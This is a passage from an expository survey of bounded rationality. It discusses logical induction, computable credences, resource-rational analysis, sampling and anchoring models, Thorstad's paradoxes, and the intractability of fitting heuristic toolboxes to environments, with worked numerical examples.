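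Oesterheld and colleagues prove that limited agents can satisfy both demands, and that those who do avoid Dutch books in the limit. The theory also covers cases in which logical omniscience leads to contradiction. Suppose one option pays ½, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own decision procedure picks the first option and 0 if it picks the second. An agent who knew all the logical facts would know her choice in advance and would then prefer the other option. If she learns from experience instead, she can settle on the first option and expect ½.

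These results concern a long series of decisions, and they do not require the agent to treat remote digits as even bets from the start. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell us the best way to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to accept on a single mathematical conjecture. The theory is therefore little help to someone who has to decide once, today, and more useful to someone who will face many similar problems and can learn how each choice turned out.

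### Credences that a program could compute

Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2026) makes a much smaller concession to human limits. It ignores constraints on time and memory, and requires only that a program could calculate the agent's credences to any desired accuracy. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses a similar framework to study how such agents converge on the truth.

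Lopez-Wild's main result concerns how credences add up. *Finite additivity* says that, for a finite list of incompatible claims, the credence that one of them is true is the sum of the credences in each. *Countable additivity* extends this rule to infinite lists. De Finetti rejected the extension because it rules out a fair lottery over all the natural numbers. The chances must total 1, since some number is certain to win, but equal positive chances would add up to infinity and chances of 0 would add up to 0. Someone who accepts only finite additivity can give each number a chance of 0 and still be certain that some number will win.

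Lopez-Wild's theorem shows that a probability measure cannot be computable if it is finitely but not countably additive. The theorem applies when a countable family of sets generates all the sets that have probabilities, and when the program receives each set in a particular code, based on which other sets it contains or is contained in. The paper's abstract says more broadly that there are no computable finitely additive probability measures, but countably additive measures are also finitely additive, and many of them are computable.

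De Finetti's lottery illustrates the argument. Suppose a program learns that a set contains 1, then that it contains 2, and so on. If the set contains every number, its probability is 1, so the program must eventually output an estimate above ½. But by then it has seen only finitely many numbers, and if the set contains no others, its probability is 0.

What the program can compute depends on how it receives the sets. If the sets are restricted to those that are finite or leave out only finitely many numbers, each can be described by a finite list of the numbers it contains or leaves out. A program given these descriptions can easily assign 0 to the finite sets and 1 to the others. This measure is finitely but not countably additive.

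Lopez-Wild concludes that limited agents with coherent credences must satisfy countable additivity. But for someone with credences in only finitely many claims, countable and finite additivity are equivalent. His framework is better at showing that agents can't meet a norm than that they can. For example, a program could complete Cherniak's truth table, but not in any useful time.

### Where to draw the line

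The designers of these systems have to decide how much to demand of a reasoner, because logic does not settle this. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework does not depend on polynomial time. A stricter limit on the traders would give a faster but "dumber" inductor. In depth-bounded logic, someone has to choose both the depth and which claims a reasoner may temporarily assume, and allowing more assumptions can reduce the depth an inference needs. A person who misses an inference that needs depth 2 has made a mistake if the limit is set at 2, but not if it is set at 1.

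What people can do varies with the time available and how much is at stake, so it doesn't give us one fixed place to draw the line. The searcher may reasonably stop at depth 0 when she is deciding where to look for Ann, and go further if Ann urgently needs medicine. Explaining why requires comparing the likely benefit of more thinking with the time and effort it takes, and none of these systems includes that comparison.

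The original norms are also still used to check the weaker ones. D'Agostino's rules are acceptable partly because they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite the prices' coherence in the limit as a point in favour of their criterion. A depth-bounded logic that allowed people to infer "if q then p" from "if p then q" might be just as easy to follow, but we need the classical standard to recognise that it would be a bad logic.

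## Making the best use of limited thinking

Decision theory is already a way to weigh benefits against drawbacks, so it seems natural to apply it to thinking as well as to acting. In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, the ordinary maximisation of expected utility, from *type II rationality*, maximisation that also takes into account the time and effort of deliberation.

Suppose Savage's bettor can win $10 by naming a remote digit of π, and working it out would take an afternoon she values at $30. A guess is worth $1 on average, while computing the digit would leave her $20 worse off. She should guess according to type II rationality, although coherence requires her to be certain of the correct digit.

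### From acts to methods

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people trade accuracy against effort. They measured the effort of a method by counting its elementary steps, such as reading, adding, multiplying or comparing numbers. Suppose someone is choosing among three flats and cares about four features. Weighting every feature, adding up the results for each flat and picking the highest total takes 12 multiplications, 9 additions and 2 comparisons. Picking the flat that is best on the most important feature takes only 2 comparisons, unless there is a tie.

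In their simulations, this heuristic was nearly as accurate as the full calculation when one feature mattered much more than the rest. Simple heuristics could be more accurate when there was too little time to finish the calculation. People under time pressure also looked at less information and concentrated on the most important features. On this view, a heuristic usually gives up some accuracy to save effort, whereas in a less-is-more effect it would be more accurate even if effort didn't matter.

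The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out a difficulty with type II rationality. As they interpret Good, an agent should find the best course of deliberation for each decision, but this can be harder than the decision itself. To know which lines of play are worth examining, a chess program would almost have to know the best move already. They therefore compare whole programs instead of single acts or single deliberations:

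best program = the program l, among those machine M can run, with the highest Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

Here p(E) is the probability that the machine will face environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens if it runs program l there. An agent with the best program is *bounded-optimal*. Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run. A chess program that finds the perfect move but loses on time gets no credit for it.

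The best program depends on the environment as well as the machine. Russell and Subramanian's example has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows each procedure's value in three environments, assuming an unfinished answer is worth nothing.

| Procedure | Deadline after 4 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds | No deadline, but each second costs 0.04 |
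|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | **0.20** | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 5 seconds | 0 | **0.25** | 0.30 |
| 7 seconds | 0 | 0.21 | **0.42** |

### Resource rationality

*Resource rationality* is the view that a rational mind uses the method with the best expected result after the costs of thinking are subtracted. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, develop it as a way of studying people. For a single judgment or decision, their formula is

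best method = the h, among those the brain can carry out, with the highest E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of h]

A method is judged partly by the time and mental resources it uses, which the person could have spent on other decisions. The methods the brain can carry out might include counting and remembering but not applying Bayes' theorem. The best method may still be elaborate. For example, someone who values advancing human knowledge above everything else could rationally spend thousands of hours on astrophysics.

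Lieder and Griffiths do not expect anyone to solve this formula before making a decision. They think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good methods for most of the decisions people face, so a person only has to use them. They also say that their standard gets its authority from expected utility theory, a formal norm that they apply to methods of thinking. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026), in *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, present the approach at book length, with tools for applying it and examples of how it could improve people's reasoning.

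### How many samples to take

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) consider a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. Suppose that, given everything she knows, the probability that the bridge is quicker is 0.7. She cannot access this probability directly, but she can imagine how the traffic might be. Each imagined case is a *sample*, and favours the bridge with probability 0.7.

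If she imagines one case and follows it, she chooses the bridge with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3. Her chance of being right is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If she imagines three cases and follows the majority, she chooses the bridge with probability 0.784, and her chance of being right is

0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 ≈ 0.614

With endless samples, she would always choose the bridge and be right 70% of the time. In the next table, being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0.

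| Samples | Chance of being right | Value if each sample costs 0.01 | Value if each costs 0.03 | Value if each costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.570 | **0.550** | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.584 | 0.524 | 0.314 |
| 5 | 0.635 | **0.585** | 0.485 | 0.135 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.580 | 0.440 | −0.050 |

Taking three samples instead of one raises her chance of being right by 0.034, or about 0.017 for each extra sample. If that gain isn't worth the effort of each extra sample, she does better with one sample than with three.

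The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision from a further piece of thinking, minus the value of the time and effort it takes. One rule is to stop thinking when the next step has no positive value. In 2005 Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed that people do something like this, and a later experiment found that their model predicted how people search for information in a simple choice task. But someone who follows the rule can stop too early. After the driver has taken one sample, a second has no benefit by itself. If it agrees with the first, her choice stays the same, and if it disagrees, both options look equally good. She would therefore stop after one sample even if sampling took almost no time or effort, although two more samples together would help.

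The main drawback of thinking is often the time it takes. Suppose acting takes one second, so someone can make 100 random guesses in 100 seconds and get about 50 right. If she also spends a second drawing a sample before each decision, she can make only 50 decisions, so she can't get more than 50 right. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, random guessing gains nothing on average, so some thought is worthwhile. Vul and colleagues calculated that one sample per decision is then best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They averaged over questions of varying difficulty, for which one sample gives 67% accuracy, three give 70% and the maximum is 75%.

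The example assumes that the driver can draw samples from the right distribution, which may be the hardest part. For complicated problems, drawing such samples is intractable for the same reasons that approximate Bayesian inference is. Vul and colleagues accept that a single sample may require a lot of calculation, and take this as another reason to draw few. It is a good reason if the driver can produce accurate samples at all, but the argument about how many to draw does not show that she can.

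### Do people stop thinking at the right point?

In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as how long a cake will bake if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to Bayesian predictions based on real baking times. Individual answers were spread out in much the same way as the baking times a Bayesian would consider possible, as if each person had drawn one sample from those times. But people who each remembered only a cake or two would give similar results. Michael Mozer and colleagues objected in 2008 that someone who uses two samples is doing something quite different from Bayesian inference. Vul and colleagues reply that using so few samples can be the best way for someone with a limited mind to approximate it.

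Experiments on *probability matching* provide a better test. People repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will occur when, for example, one happens 70% of the time. They would be right most often if they always chose the likelier outcome, but many choose it about 70% of the time, which makes them right only 58% of the time. Someone who drew one sample before each guess would also choose it about 70% of the time. Someone who kept sampling until one outcome was two ahead would choose it about 84% of the time, after an average of 3.4 samples. Vul and colleagues used this relationship between sampling and choice to estimate how many samples people drew in 25 studies. People seemed to draw more samples when they had more money to gain from choosing well, with a correlation of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

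Resource rationality predicts a correlation in this direction. However, the studies differed in other ways, and the estimates are based on the assumption that people decide by sampling. The correlation also doesn't show whether people used the best number of samples, since almost any theory in which people try harder for larger rewards would predict the same correlation.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to *anchoring*, the tendency of numerical estimates to stay too close to a starting value. A person who is asked when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and not move far enough towards the correct answer, 1789. In their model, a person considers random adjustments to her current guess and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that would lead her to the Bayesian answer if she continued long enough, but each adjustment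 takes time.

A simplified calculation shows why she should stop early. Suppose her first guess is off by 100, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, and she loses one point for each unit of error in her final estimate. If she also loses five points for each adjustment, she should stop once the error is below 25, which happens after seven adjustments, when the error is about 21. If she loses ten points for each adjustment, she should stop after four, with an error of about 41. Stopping at the best point therefore leaves her estimate biased towards the anchor, and the bias is larger when she loses more points for the time she spends.

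Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, tested this prediction by varying the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for error was high, whether they or the experimenters had supplied the anchor. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of 25 studies, because the researchers controlled the penalties. It supports the claim that people respond sensibly to such penalties, but not necessarily the details of the model. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. That counts most heavily against theories in which people move steadily towards the answer. In Lieder and Griffiths's model, a person sometimes moves back, though on average her guesses must still drift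 away from a bad anchor.

The approach has also led to a new prediction. In another experiment, people chose among bets whose payoffs were hidden until they clicked on them. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best method when stakes were low and one outcome was much more probable than the others. The method it found was to look only at payoffs for the most probable outcome and take the first bet whose payoff was high enough. Nobody had described this heuristic before, and in a follow-up experiment, people used it for just this kind of problem.

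People also depart from the calculated optimum. In a planning task, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent, but chose the same next step as the optimal method only about 55% of the time. Many of their departures must have done little harm. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that there is little pressure on learning and evolution to produce the best method when many others do almost as well. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather too much evidence before answering, which conflicts with the common complaint that people think too little.

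### Which limits count as fixed

The best method depends on which methods are available. Someone who ignores the base rate when she interprets a medical test may be doing the best she can with the methods she can use now. But a short lesson on natural frequencies would let her get the right answer, so ignoring the base rate may not be best if we also count methods she could learn in less than two hours. Lieder and Griffiths treat a person's limits as fixed while they work out the best method, but note that brain development and exhaustion can change them. They also say that we should judge each person by her own limits, because a memory strategy that suits someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold four.

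In a commentary on their article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that researchers appeal to different limits in different areas, such as time in one and memory in another, with nothing to restrict the choice. They proposed a single limit on how much information the mind can carry. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021) describe a theory of this kind that aims to explain why people choose inconsistently and repeat their past choices. Suppose that p(a) is how often someone chooses option a out of habit, and that departing from habit has a cost of λ for each unit of information it requires. Then she does best to choose a with a probability proportional to

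p(a) × e^(U(a)/λ)

Suppose one option is worth 1, another is worth 0, and λ is 1. If she has no habit, she should choose the better option 73% of the time. If she habitually chooses the worse option 80% of the time, she should choose the better one only 40% of the time. This is the best policy once we include the effort of changing her habit, even though it looks like a stubborn mistake.

A similar calculation can justify conditionalization. Hypotheses take the place of options, old credences take the place of the habit, and the utility of each hypothesis is the logarithm of how probable it makes the evidence. With λ at 1, the best new credences are proportional to the old credence in each hypothesis times the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, as conditionalization requires. *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (Icard 2018) looks for broad conditions under which Bayesian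 agents would be rational even though computation takes resources, and illustrates the approach with a measure of resource use inspired by thermodynamics.

But the work that thinking takes cannot depend only on the amount of information involved. A decimal digit of π provides at most about 3.3 bits of information, whether it is the tenth or the trillionth, but the trillionth takes far more work to find. Lieder and Griffiths similarly replied to Bates and his colleagues that some limits concern how much a mind can represent and others how much it can compute.

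### Can a cost excuse any error?

For any odd number of samples the driver might take, some cost makes that number the best. If we infer her cost from the number she takes, we will conclude that she takes the best number, whether it is one or 101. We learn nothing about her rationality from this, because we chose the cost to produce that conclusion.

To test whether she is resource-rational, we have to hold the cost fixed and change something else. If each sample costs 0.03, she should take one when the prize is 1 and three when it is 2. If she still takes only one, she is making a mistake. Lieder and Griffiths similarly recommend that researchers ideally measure limits such as processing speed and memory independently. If researchers have to estimate a limit from people's behaviour, they should judge the model by how well it predicts other behaviour. Only an independently established limit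 can support a verdict about how people ought to reason. Lieder and Griffiths admit that researchers often estimate limits by fitting a model to data, and that uncertainty about the limits can make models hard to refute.

In another commentary, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued that everyday failures of memory do not look like optimal trade-offs. Lieder and Griffiths replied that a method can be the best on average and still fail in particular cases. They suggested that human memory may be better suited to tasks that mattered in our evolutionary past, such as finding one's way, than to remembering a ten-digit number. The point about averages is correct, but the suggestion about evolution gives theorists another quantity to adjust. Even if the mental resources needed to avoid a failure cannot plausibly explain it, the memory system that produced it might still be optimal for some past environment,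 and we know much less about past environments than about working memory.

### Is the best method harder to find than the answer?

If we compare programs instead of deliberations, the agent does not have to find the best method during each decision, which avoids an endless regress of deciding how to decide. But someone or something still has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian's chess computer has 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs. Russell and Subramanian prove which programs are best for simple tasks such as sorting mail, where the program is a sequence of ready-made procedures. For a wider range of programs, they think strict bounded optimality is probably too difficult to achieve.

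They also propose a more modest standard, which a program meets if, given a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as any other program does on the original machine. A designer can meet this standard without knowing the deadline in advance. The designer takes the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and runs them one after another until a signal indicates that time is up. On a machine four times as fast, this combination does at least as well as the best program for any particular pattern of deadlines does on the original machine.

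For people, Lieder and Griffiths attribute the search for good methods to evolution and learning. This explains how someone could have a good method without working it out, but evolution and learning have limits too, and an intractable search remains intractable when they carry it out. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and do not expect people's methods to be perfectly resource-rational. The best available method is by definition one that a limited agent could use, but she may have no feasible way to get it. In that case, if we treat this standard as a command, "ought implies can" is a problem for it as well.

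Finding the best method is even harder in Savage's large worlds because, as Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues objected, people cannot specify the probabilities that the calculation requires. Lieder and Griffiths have a version of their formula for uncertain environments, which averages a method's performance over every environment that fits the available information. But using it requires listing those environments and assigning each a weight, so the difficulty remains. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledged that researchers had so far applied their methods for discovering heuristics only to laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure.

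### A standard or a research tool

Proponents describe the status of resource rationality differently. Lieder (2020) calls it "the first realistic and mathematically precise normative standard of human rationality". In their joint article, Lieder and Griffiths propose that psychologists redefine a cognitive bias as a violation of resource rationality instead of logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. Yet they also call their approach a methodological device, and insist in reply to critics that they are not arguing that people are resource-rational. Icard, in *Resource Rationality*, uses the theory both to evaluate reasoners and to generate hypotheses about how minds work.

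The roles are compatible but need different evidence. A psychologist can assume that people use the best available method, derive a prediction from that assumption, and learn something when the prediction fails. Anyone who defends the theory as a standard has to argue that people ought to reason this way, which a good fit with their behaviour does not establish.

*Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* accepts that the appeal to limited resources may make sense as a method, but sees too little reason to treat it as a new account of what makes beliefs rational. If the driver imagines a single traffic jam on the bridge and takes the tunnel, for example, she may have used her time as well as possible. But given what she knows, the bridge is still more likely to be quicker, and the time she saved by not thinking longer is not evidence that the tunnel is quicker.

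## How a reasoner chooses a heuristic

The driver who imagines one traffic jam and then takes the tunnel is using a method, and how good it is depends on her situation. The same is true of the heuristics that did well in prediction contests. Take-the-best suits problems in which one cue outweighs the rest, and the 1/N rule suits investors with many options and short records. A person with several heuristics therefore needs a way to match them to problems. That could be a formal rule, such as "use the method with the highest expected utility". It could also be another heuristic, but then something must match that heuristic to its environment too.

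### A regress of decisions

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates the problem using the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At the lowest level, her options are sums of money. But she also has to decide how to think about the sums, for example by copying a colleague or building a spreadsheet. This is a second decision problem, and since she could approach it in several ways too, there is a third. Each new level seems to improve the description of her situation for the same reason as the one before, so there is no obvious place to stop.

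Some theorists have tried to solve the whole series at once. In 1991 Barton Lipman showed that the problems converge to a limit, in which a rational agent could take the best option. In 2000 Philippe Mongin looked for an act that rational choice at every higher level would lead to. According to Thorstad, he found one only for agents whose deliberation leads to the same act whatever the world is like, and who therefore ignore their evidence. Thorstad also doubts that limited people face such problems, because each level takes much more effort to solve than the last and brings less benefit.

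Gigerenzer and Sturm point out that Kant described a similar regress in 1781. To apply a rule, we have to recognise the cases that fall under it. If a second rule told us how to recognise them, we would need a third rule to apply the second. Kant concluded that applying rules requires judgment, which people acquire through training and experience.

Kant's argument shows that a person must at some point apply a rule without consulting another. A rule may still describe what she does, or be used to evaluate it. A fluent speaker orders her words correctly without looking up the grammar, and a grammarian can still say which rules her sentences follow. Similarly, people's choices among heuristics could conform to a formal rule that nobody consults. The regress about saving raises the further question of what counts as rational when every choice depends on another one.

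### Rational deliberation and irrational acts

In Thorstad's other paradox, someone booking a hotel for a conference decides to take the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Her heuristic was a sensible way to save time, and she applied it correctly. But she had more reason to book the $100 room, and would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out. She seems to have acted irrationally on the basis of rational deliberation. The economist Frank Knight accepted this kind of conclusion in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes too much effort.

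The paradox arises only if the heuristic ignores something the shopper already knows. If she had stopped searching before she saw the $100 room, her booking could have had the highest expected utility of the options she knew about.

One way to avoid the paradox is to weaken the norm, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a view like this in 1984. On this view, the hotel booking is rational, and a shopper can rationally buy a decent bottle of vinegar without spending half an hour comparing them all. But someone selling a house can also rationally refuse a higher price that would involve no extra delay or risk. Thorstad sees no good reason to refuse the money, which the seller could at least give to charity. He adds that people often withdraw a judgment rather than defend it as good enough, for example when they learn that they rated a conjunction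 as more probable than one of its parts.

Weakening the norm does not stop the regress either. Someone who satisfices still has to set a threshold, choose an order in which to look at the options and decide when to adjust the threshold. She could deliberate about each of these.

Another of Thorstad's arguments against weakening is less convincing. A mother who is preoccupied with food and bills takes out a loan she cannot repay, and her family loses its home. Thorstad argues that because her family can blame her, she must have acted irrationally. But under Steinberger's distinction between evaluation and appraisal, the loan can be a bad choice even if nobody should blame her for it, so Thorstad's argument does not need to appeal to blame.

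The other common response is to judge an act by the deliberation that produced it, which Thorstad calls *indirection*. Simon took this view in 1976, when he called behaviour procedurally rational if it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On this view, the booking is rational because it was rational to choose by satisficing.

Thorstad's objection uses a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. People who get it wrong seem to replace "$1 more than the ball" with "$1".

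Not checking quick answers can still be a good policy. Suppose that checking takes effort worth 1 point, that an error loses 10 points, and that 5% of quick answers are wrong. Someone who always checks loses 1 point per question, while someone who never checks loses 0.5 on average, so it is rational not to check. If the rationality of that decision carries over to the reasoning and then to the answer, believing that the ball costs 10 cents is not irrational. Thorstad thinks we should be able to say that the person reasoned badly but decided rationally not to check.

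A defender of indirection could reply that rationality passes down only one step, from the reasoning to the answer. The reasoning about the ball was bad, so the answer was irrational too. This reply deals with the puzzle, but indirection then no longer solves the regress, because that solution needs verdicts at the higher levels to settle all the lower ones.

Thorstad's own proposal, *level separation*, applies the standard separately at each level. Booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility. Satisficing is rational if no other way of choosing a room has a higher expected utility, counting the time and effort of choosing. The shopper's booking fails the first test while her method passes the second, which is consistent because one test evaluates the room and the other evaluates how she chose it. The vinegar shopper no longer needs a weaker norm, since grabbing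 a decent bottle can be the best method even if another bottle is better.

Separating the levels also makes the regress less of a problem. Each decision problem has its own solution, so nobody has to solve them all together. People face only the levels at which they have options, perhaps the first few, and the best option at a high level may be not to deliberate. They may handle questions about their own reasoning mostly by responding to feelings that arise as they think, without forming a theory of how they reason.

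Of the three views, level separation gives the best account of evaluation, but it is incomplete as advice. The shopper can hardly satisfy both tests except by luck, because a heuristic that ignores large savings will sometimes miss the best room. Advice has to be about one level, and the method is the obvious choice because she can settle on it in advance. Thorstad thinks theorists should pay at least as much attention to methods as to acts, but his view does not explain how anyone comes to have a good method, which is partly a question for psychology.

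### How people pick a method

Gigerenzer and Sturm describe three influences on which heuristic people use, and they call the selection process mostly unconscious and only partly understood. One influence is memory. Suppose someone is betting on the 2003 Wimbledon match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. If she has heard only of Roddick, she can use the *recognition heuristic*, which is to choose the option she recognises. If she recognises both names but knows nothing else, she can choose the one that came to mind faster. She can use take-the-best only if she knows some facts about the players.

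The environment also influences which heuristic a reasoner chooses. Recognising the name of a Swiss city is a good clue to its population, with a validity of 0.86, but useless for judging its distance from the town of Interlaken, with a validity of 0.51. In a 2006 study by Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of participants relied on recognition to judge the cities' populations, but only 54% did so to judge the same cities' distances from Interlaken. People were therefore sensitive to whether the heuristic worked.

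The remaining influence is feedback. An older idea was that people weigh the costs and benefits of each strategy before choosing one. *The importance of learning when making inferences* notes that this may lead to a regress, because it is unclear which strategy people would use to do the weighing. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that people learn which strategies to use from the rewards they get. Each strategy has an *expectancy*, q, and people choose strategies in proportion to their expectancies:

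probability of choosing strategy i = q(i) / (sum of q for all strategies)

After using a strategy, a person adds the reward to its expectancy:

new q(i) = old q(i) + reward

Suppose someone starts with an expectancy of 15 for weighing all the cues and 5 for take-the-best. She will use take-the-best with probability 5/20, or 0.25. If she tries it and wins 5 points, its expectancy rises to 10, and she will use it next time with probability 10/25, or 0.40. She needs only a running total for each strategy to choose between them.

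The same rule implies that old habits change slowly. If her expectancies were already 150 and 50, the same win would raise the probability only from 0.25 to 55/205, or about 0.27. *The importance of learning when making inferences* uses the theory to explain why participants in a 2006 experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer were slow to adapt when the environment changed. It also reanalyses a 2003 study by Ben Newell and colleagues, and finds that people did not know at first which strategy would succeed but learned it during the experiment.

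A person who follows this rule learns which strategy works best on average, but problems differ. *Model-Based Strategy Selection Learning* (2015) proposes that people learn to predict, from the features of a problem, how accurate each strategy will be and how long it will take. They then choose the strategy with the best predicted trade-off. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea as part of their work on resource rationality. A simple version gives each strategy a score:

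score = reward × predicted chance of being right − cost per second × predicted time

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and each second costs 0.1. Take-the-best takes 3 seconds and weighing all the cues takes 12.

| | One cue stands out | Cues matter about equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right: take-the-best | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chance of being right: weighing all cues | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Score: take-the-best | **8.7** | 5.7 |
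| Score: weighing all cues | 8.0 | **7.3** |

If both kinds of problem are equally common, weighing all the cues scores 7.65 on average and take-the-best scores 7.2. A reasoner who knows only these averages does best to weigh all the cues every time, but one who can tell the problems apart switches between the strategies and scores 8.0.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues first tested the approach on computers, where it was better than existing methods at choosing a procedure for sorting a list. In an experiment, people also quickly learned to choose suitable strategies, and their choices fitted this model but not earlier theories. *When to use which heuristic* compares the model with Rieskamp and Otto's theory and a similar one, and finds that these older theories can explain how people adapt when all the problems are of the same type. It argues that people gradually learn to make rational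 use of fallible heuristics.

In this model, people learn to approximate a formal norm, expected utility minus the cost of thinking. They use predictions based on experience, so they do not have to calculate it from scratch each time. But the model starts with a list of strategies and a set of features that could distinguish the problems, and someone facing a new kind of problem may have neither.

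### Burglars, police officers and students

Experience also seems to affect which strategy people use outside such experiments. Gigerenzer and Sturm describe a 2009 study in which Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami asked people which of two homes was more likely to be burgled. Each home had eight yes-or-no cues, such as whether it had an alarm and whether post was piling up in the letter box. The researchers classed each person as either weighing all the cues or using take-the-best. They classed 22% of graduate students as using take-the-best, compared with 72% of convicted burglars, who reported an average of 57 successful burglaries. Police officers who had investigated burglaries were similar to the burglars. *Simply criminal* (2011) also used a simple heuristic to predict burglars' judgments, this time about whether a home was occupied.

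The police officers differ from burglars in many ways but share their knowledge of burglary, which makes it more likely that experience explains why both groups differed from the students. The students also had little reason to trust one cue above the rest, as take-the-best requires. But the study compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned. Its percentages also describe how each group judged and don't measure accuracy. The burglars and police officers disagreed about which cues were important, so two experts using take-the-best could choose different homes.

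### Assembling the toolbox

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a person's collection of heuristics the *adaptive toolbox*, and suppose that evolution and learning have fitted it to the environment. They also argue that heuristics avoid the intractable computations that formal norms require. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues object in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018) that this only moves the intractability to the process that fits the heuristics to the environment.

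Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, make the objection precise. They describe an environment as a list of situations, each with certain cues present and certain actions that would be satisfactory. A heuristic is an ordered list of instructions such as "if this cue is present, take that action", with a default action at the end. Another list of the same form selects which heuristic to use. The ecological rationality of the whole toolbox is

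number of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action / total number of situations

The problem is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum score. With ten possible actions, five cues allow about 56 million toolboxes and ten cues allow about 4 × 10⁴⁵. Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. As with truth tables, the number of possibilities alone does not prove that the problem is hard.

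A simple version of the argument, based on a proof in Sweers's *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (2015), uses a planning problem known to be NP-hard. A council can build clinics in at most k villages, and wants every village to have a clinic or border on a village that has one. Each village corresponds to a situation in which the right action is "go". Each possible clinic corresponds to a cue, which is present in a village's situation if that clinic would serve the village. In one extra situation, no cue is present and the right action is "stay". A heuristic with at most k cues can get every situation right only if k clinics can serve every village. A fast general method for finding such heuristics would therefore solve the council's problem too.

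Rich and colleagues prove that adjusting a toolbox after a single change in the environment is NP-hard, even if a good toolbox is certain to exist. Suppose that all the village situations share one more cue, so that "if this cue is present, go; otherwise stay" is always right. Now add one situation in which only the shared cue is present and the right action is "wait". The rule no longer works, and a reasoner who can use only k + 1 cues has to solve the council's problem to replace it. A process that makes one small improvement at a time can therefore get stuck with a bad toolbox.

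Sweers proves that the problem becomes tractable if the environment has few cues and few possible actions. Cues that always occur together count as one, though she notes that real cues are often only partly correlated. It is also enough to limit the number of satisfactory actions in each situation instead of the total number of actions. Limiting only the size of the toolbox or the score it must reach is not enough. Her method tries every toolbox, so it is practical only when the numbers of cues and actions are very small. A computer that tested a million toolboxes a second could check all 56 million in under a minute, but would need more than 10³² years to check the 4 × 10⁴⁵.

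Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, extend the argument to resource rationality, whose defenders also rely on evolution to find good methods. They prove that finding a resource-rational design for a mind is intractable in general. Evolving a classical maximiser of expected utility would be tractable, because a short program can try every action and pick the best. This is a small advantage, since the mind running the program would then have to do the intractable computation.

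### Replies to the complexity argument

One reply is that heuristics only have to be good enough. Rich and colleagues answer that their theorem holds for any minimum score above zero, and that without a minimum, someone who never did anything satisfactory would count as rational. But a low minimum is hard to reach only in unusual environments, where there are many possible actions or some situations in which nothing works. If there are two possible actions and every situation has at least one satisfactory action, then one of the two is satisfactory at least half the time, and a reasoner can find it by counting. With ten actions, the same method finds one that is satisfactory at least a tenth of the time.

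Rich and colleagues point out that random search doesn't make the general problem tractable either, on assumptions that computer scientists widely accept, so it doesn't help to reply that evolution is partly random. Saying that humans were lucky is also a poor explanation. If a coin lands tails 100 times in a row, we look for something wrong with the coin, and because environments change, humans would have had to be lucky repeatedly.

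The success of known heuristics is better evidence. For example, people catch a ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land. Rich and colleagues accept such cases but say they cover only a small minority of the tasks people face. Researchers also chose the tasks and environments in which the heuristics succeed. A researcher who knows that famous players tend to win can easily see that picking the more recognizable player will work for tennis, but this doesn't explain how someone without that knowledge would find the heuristic.

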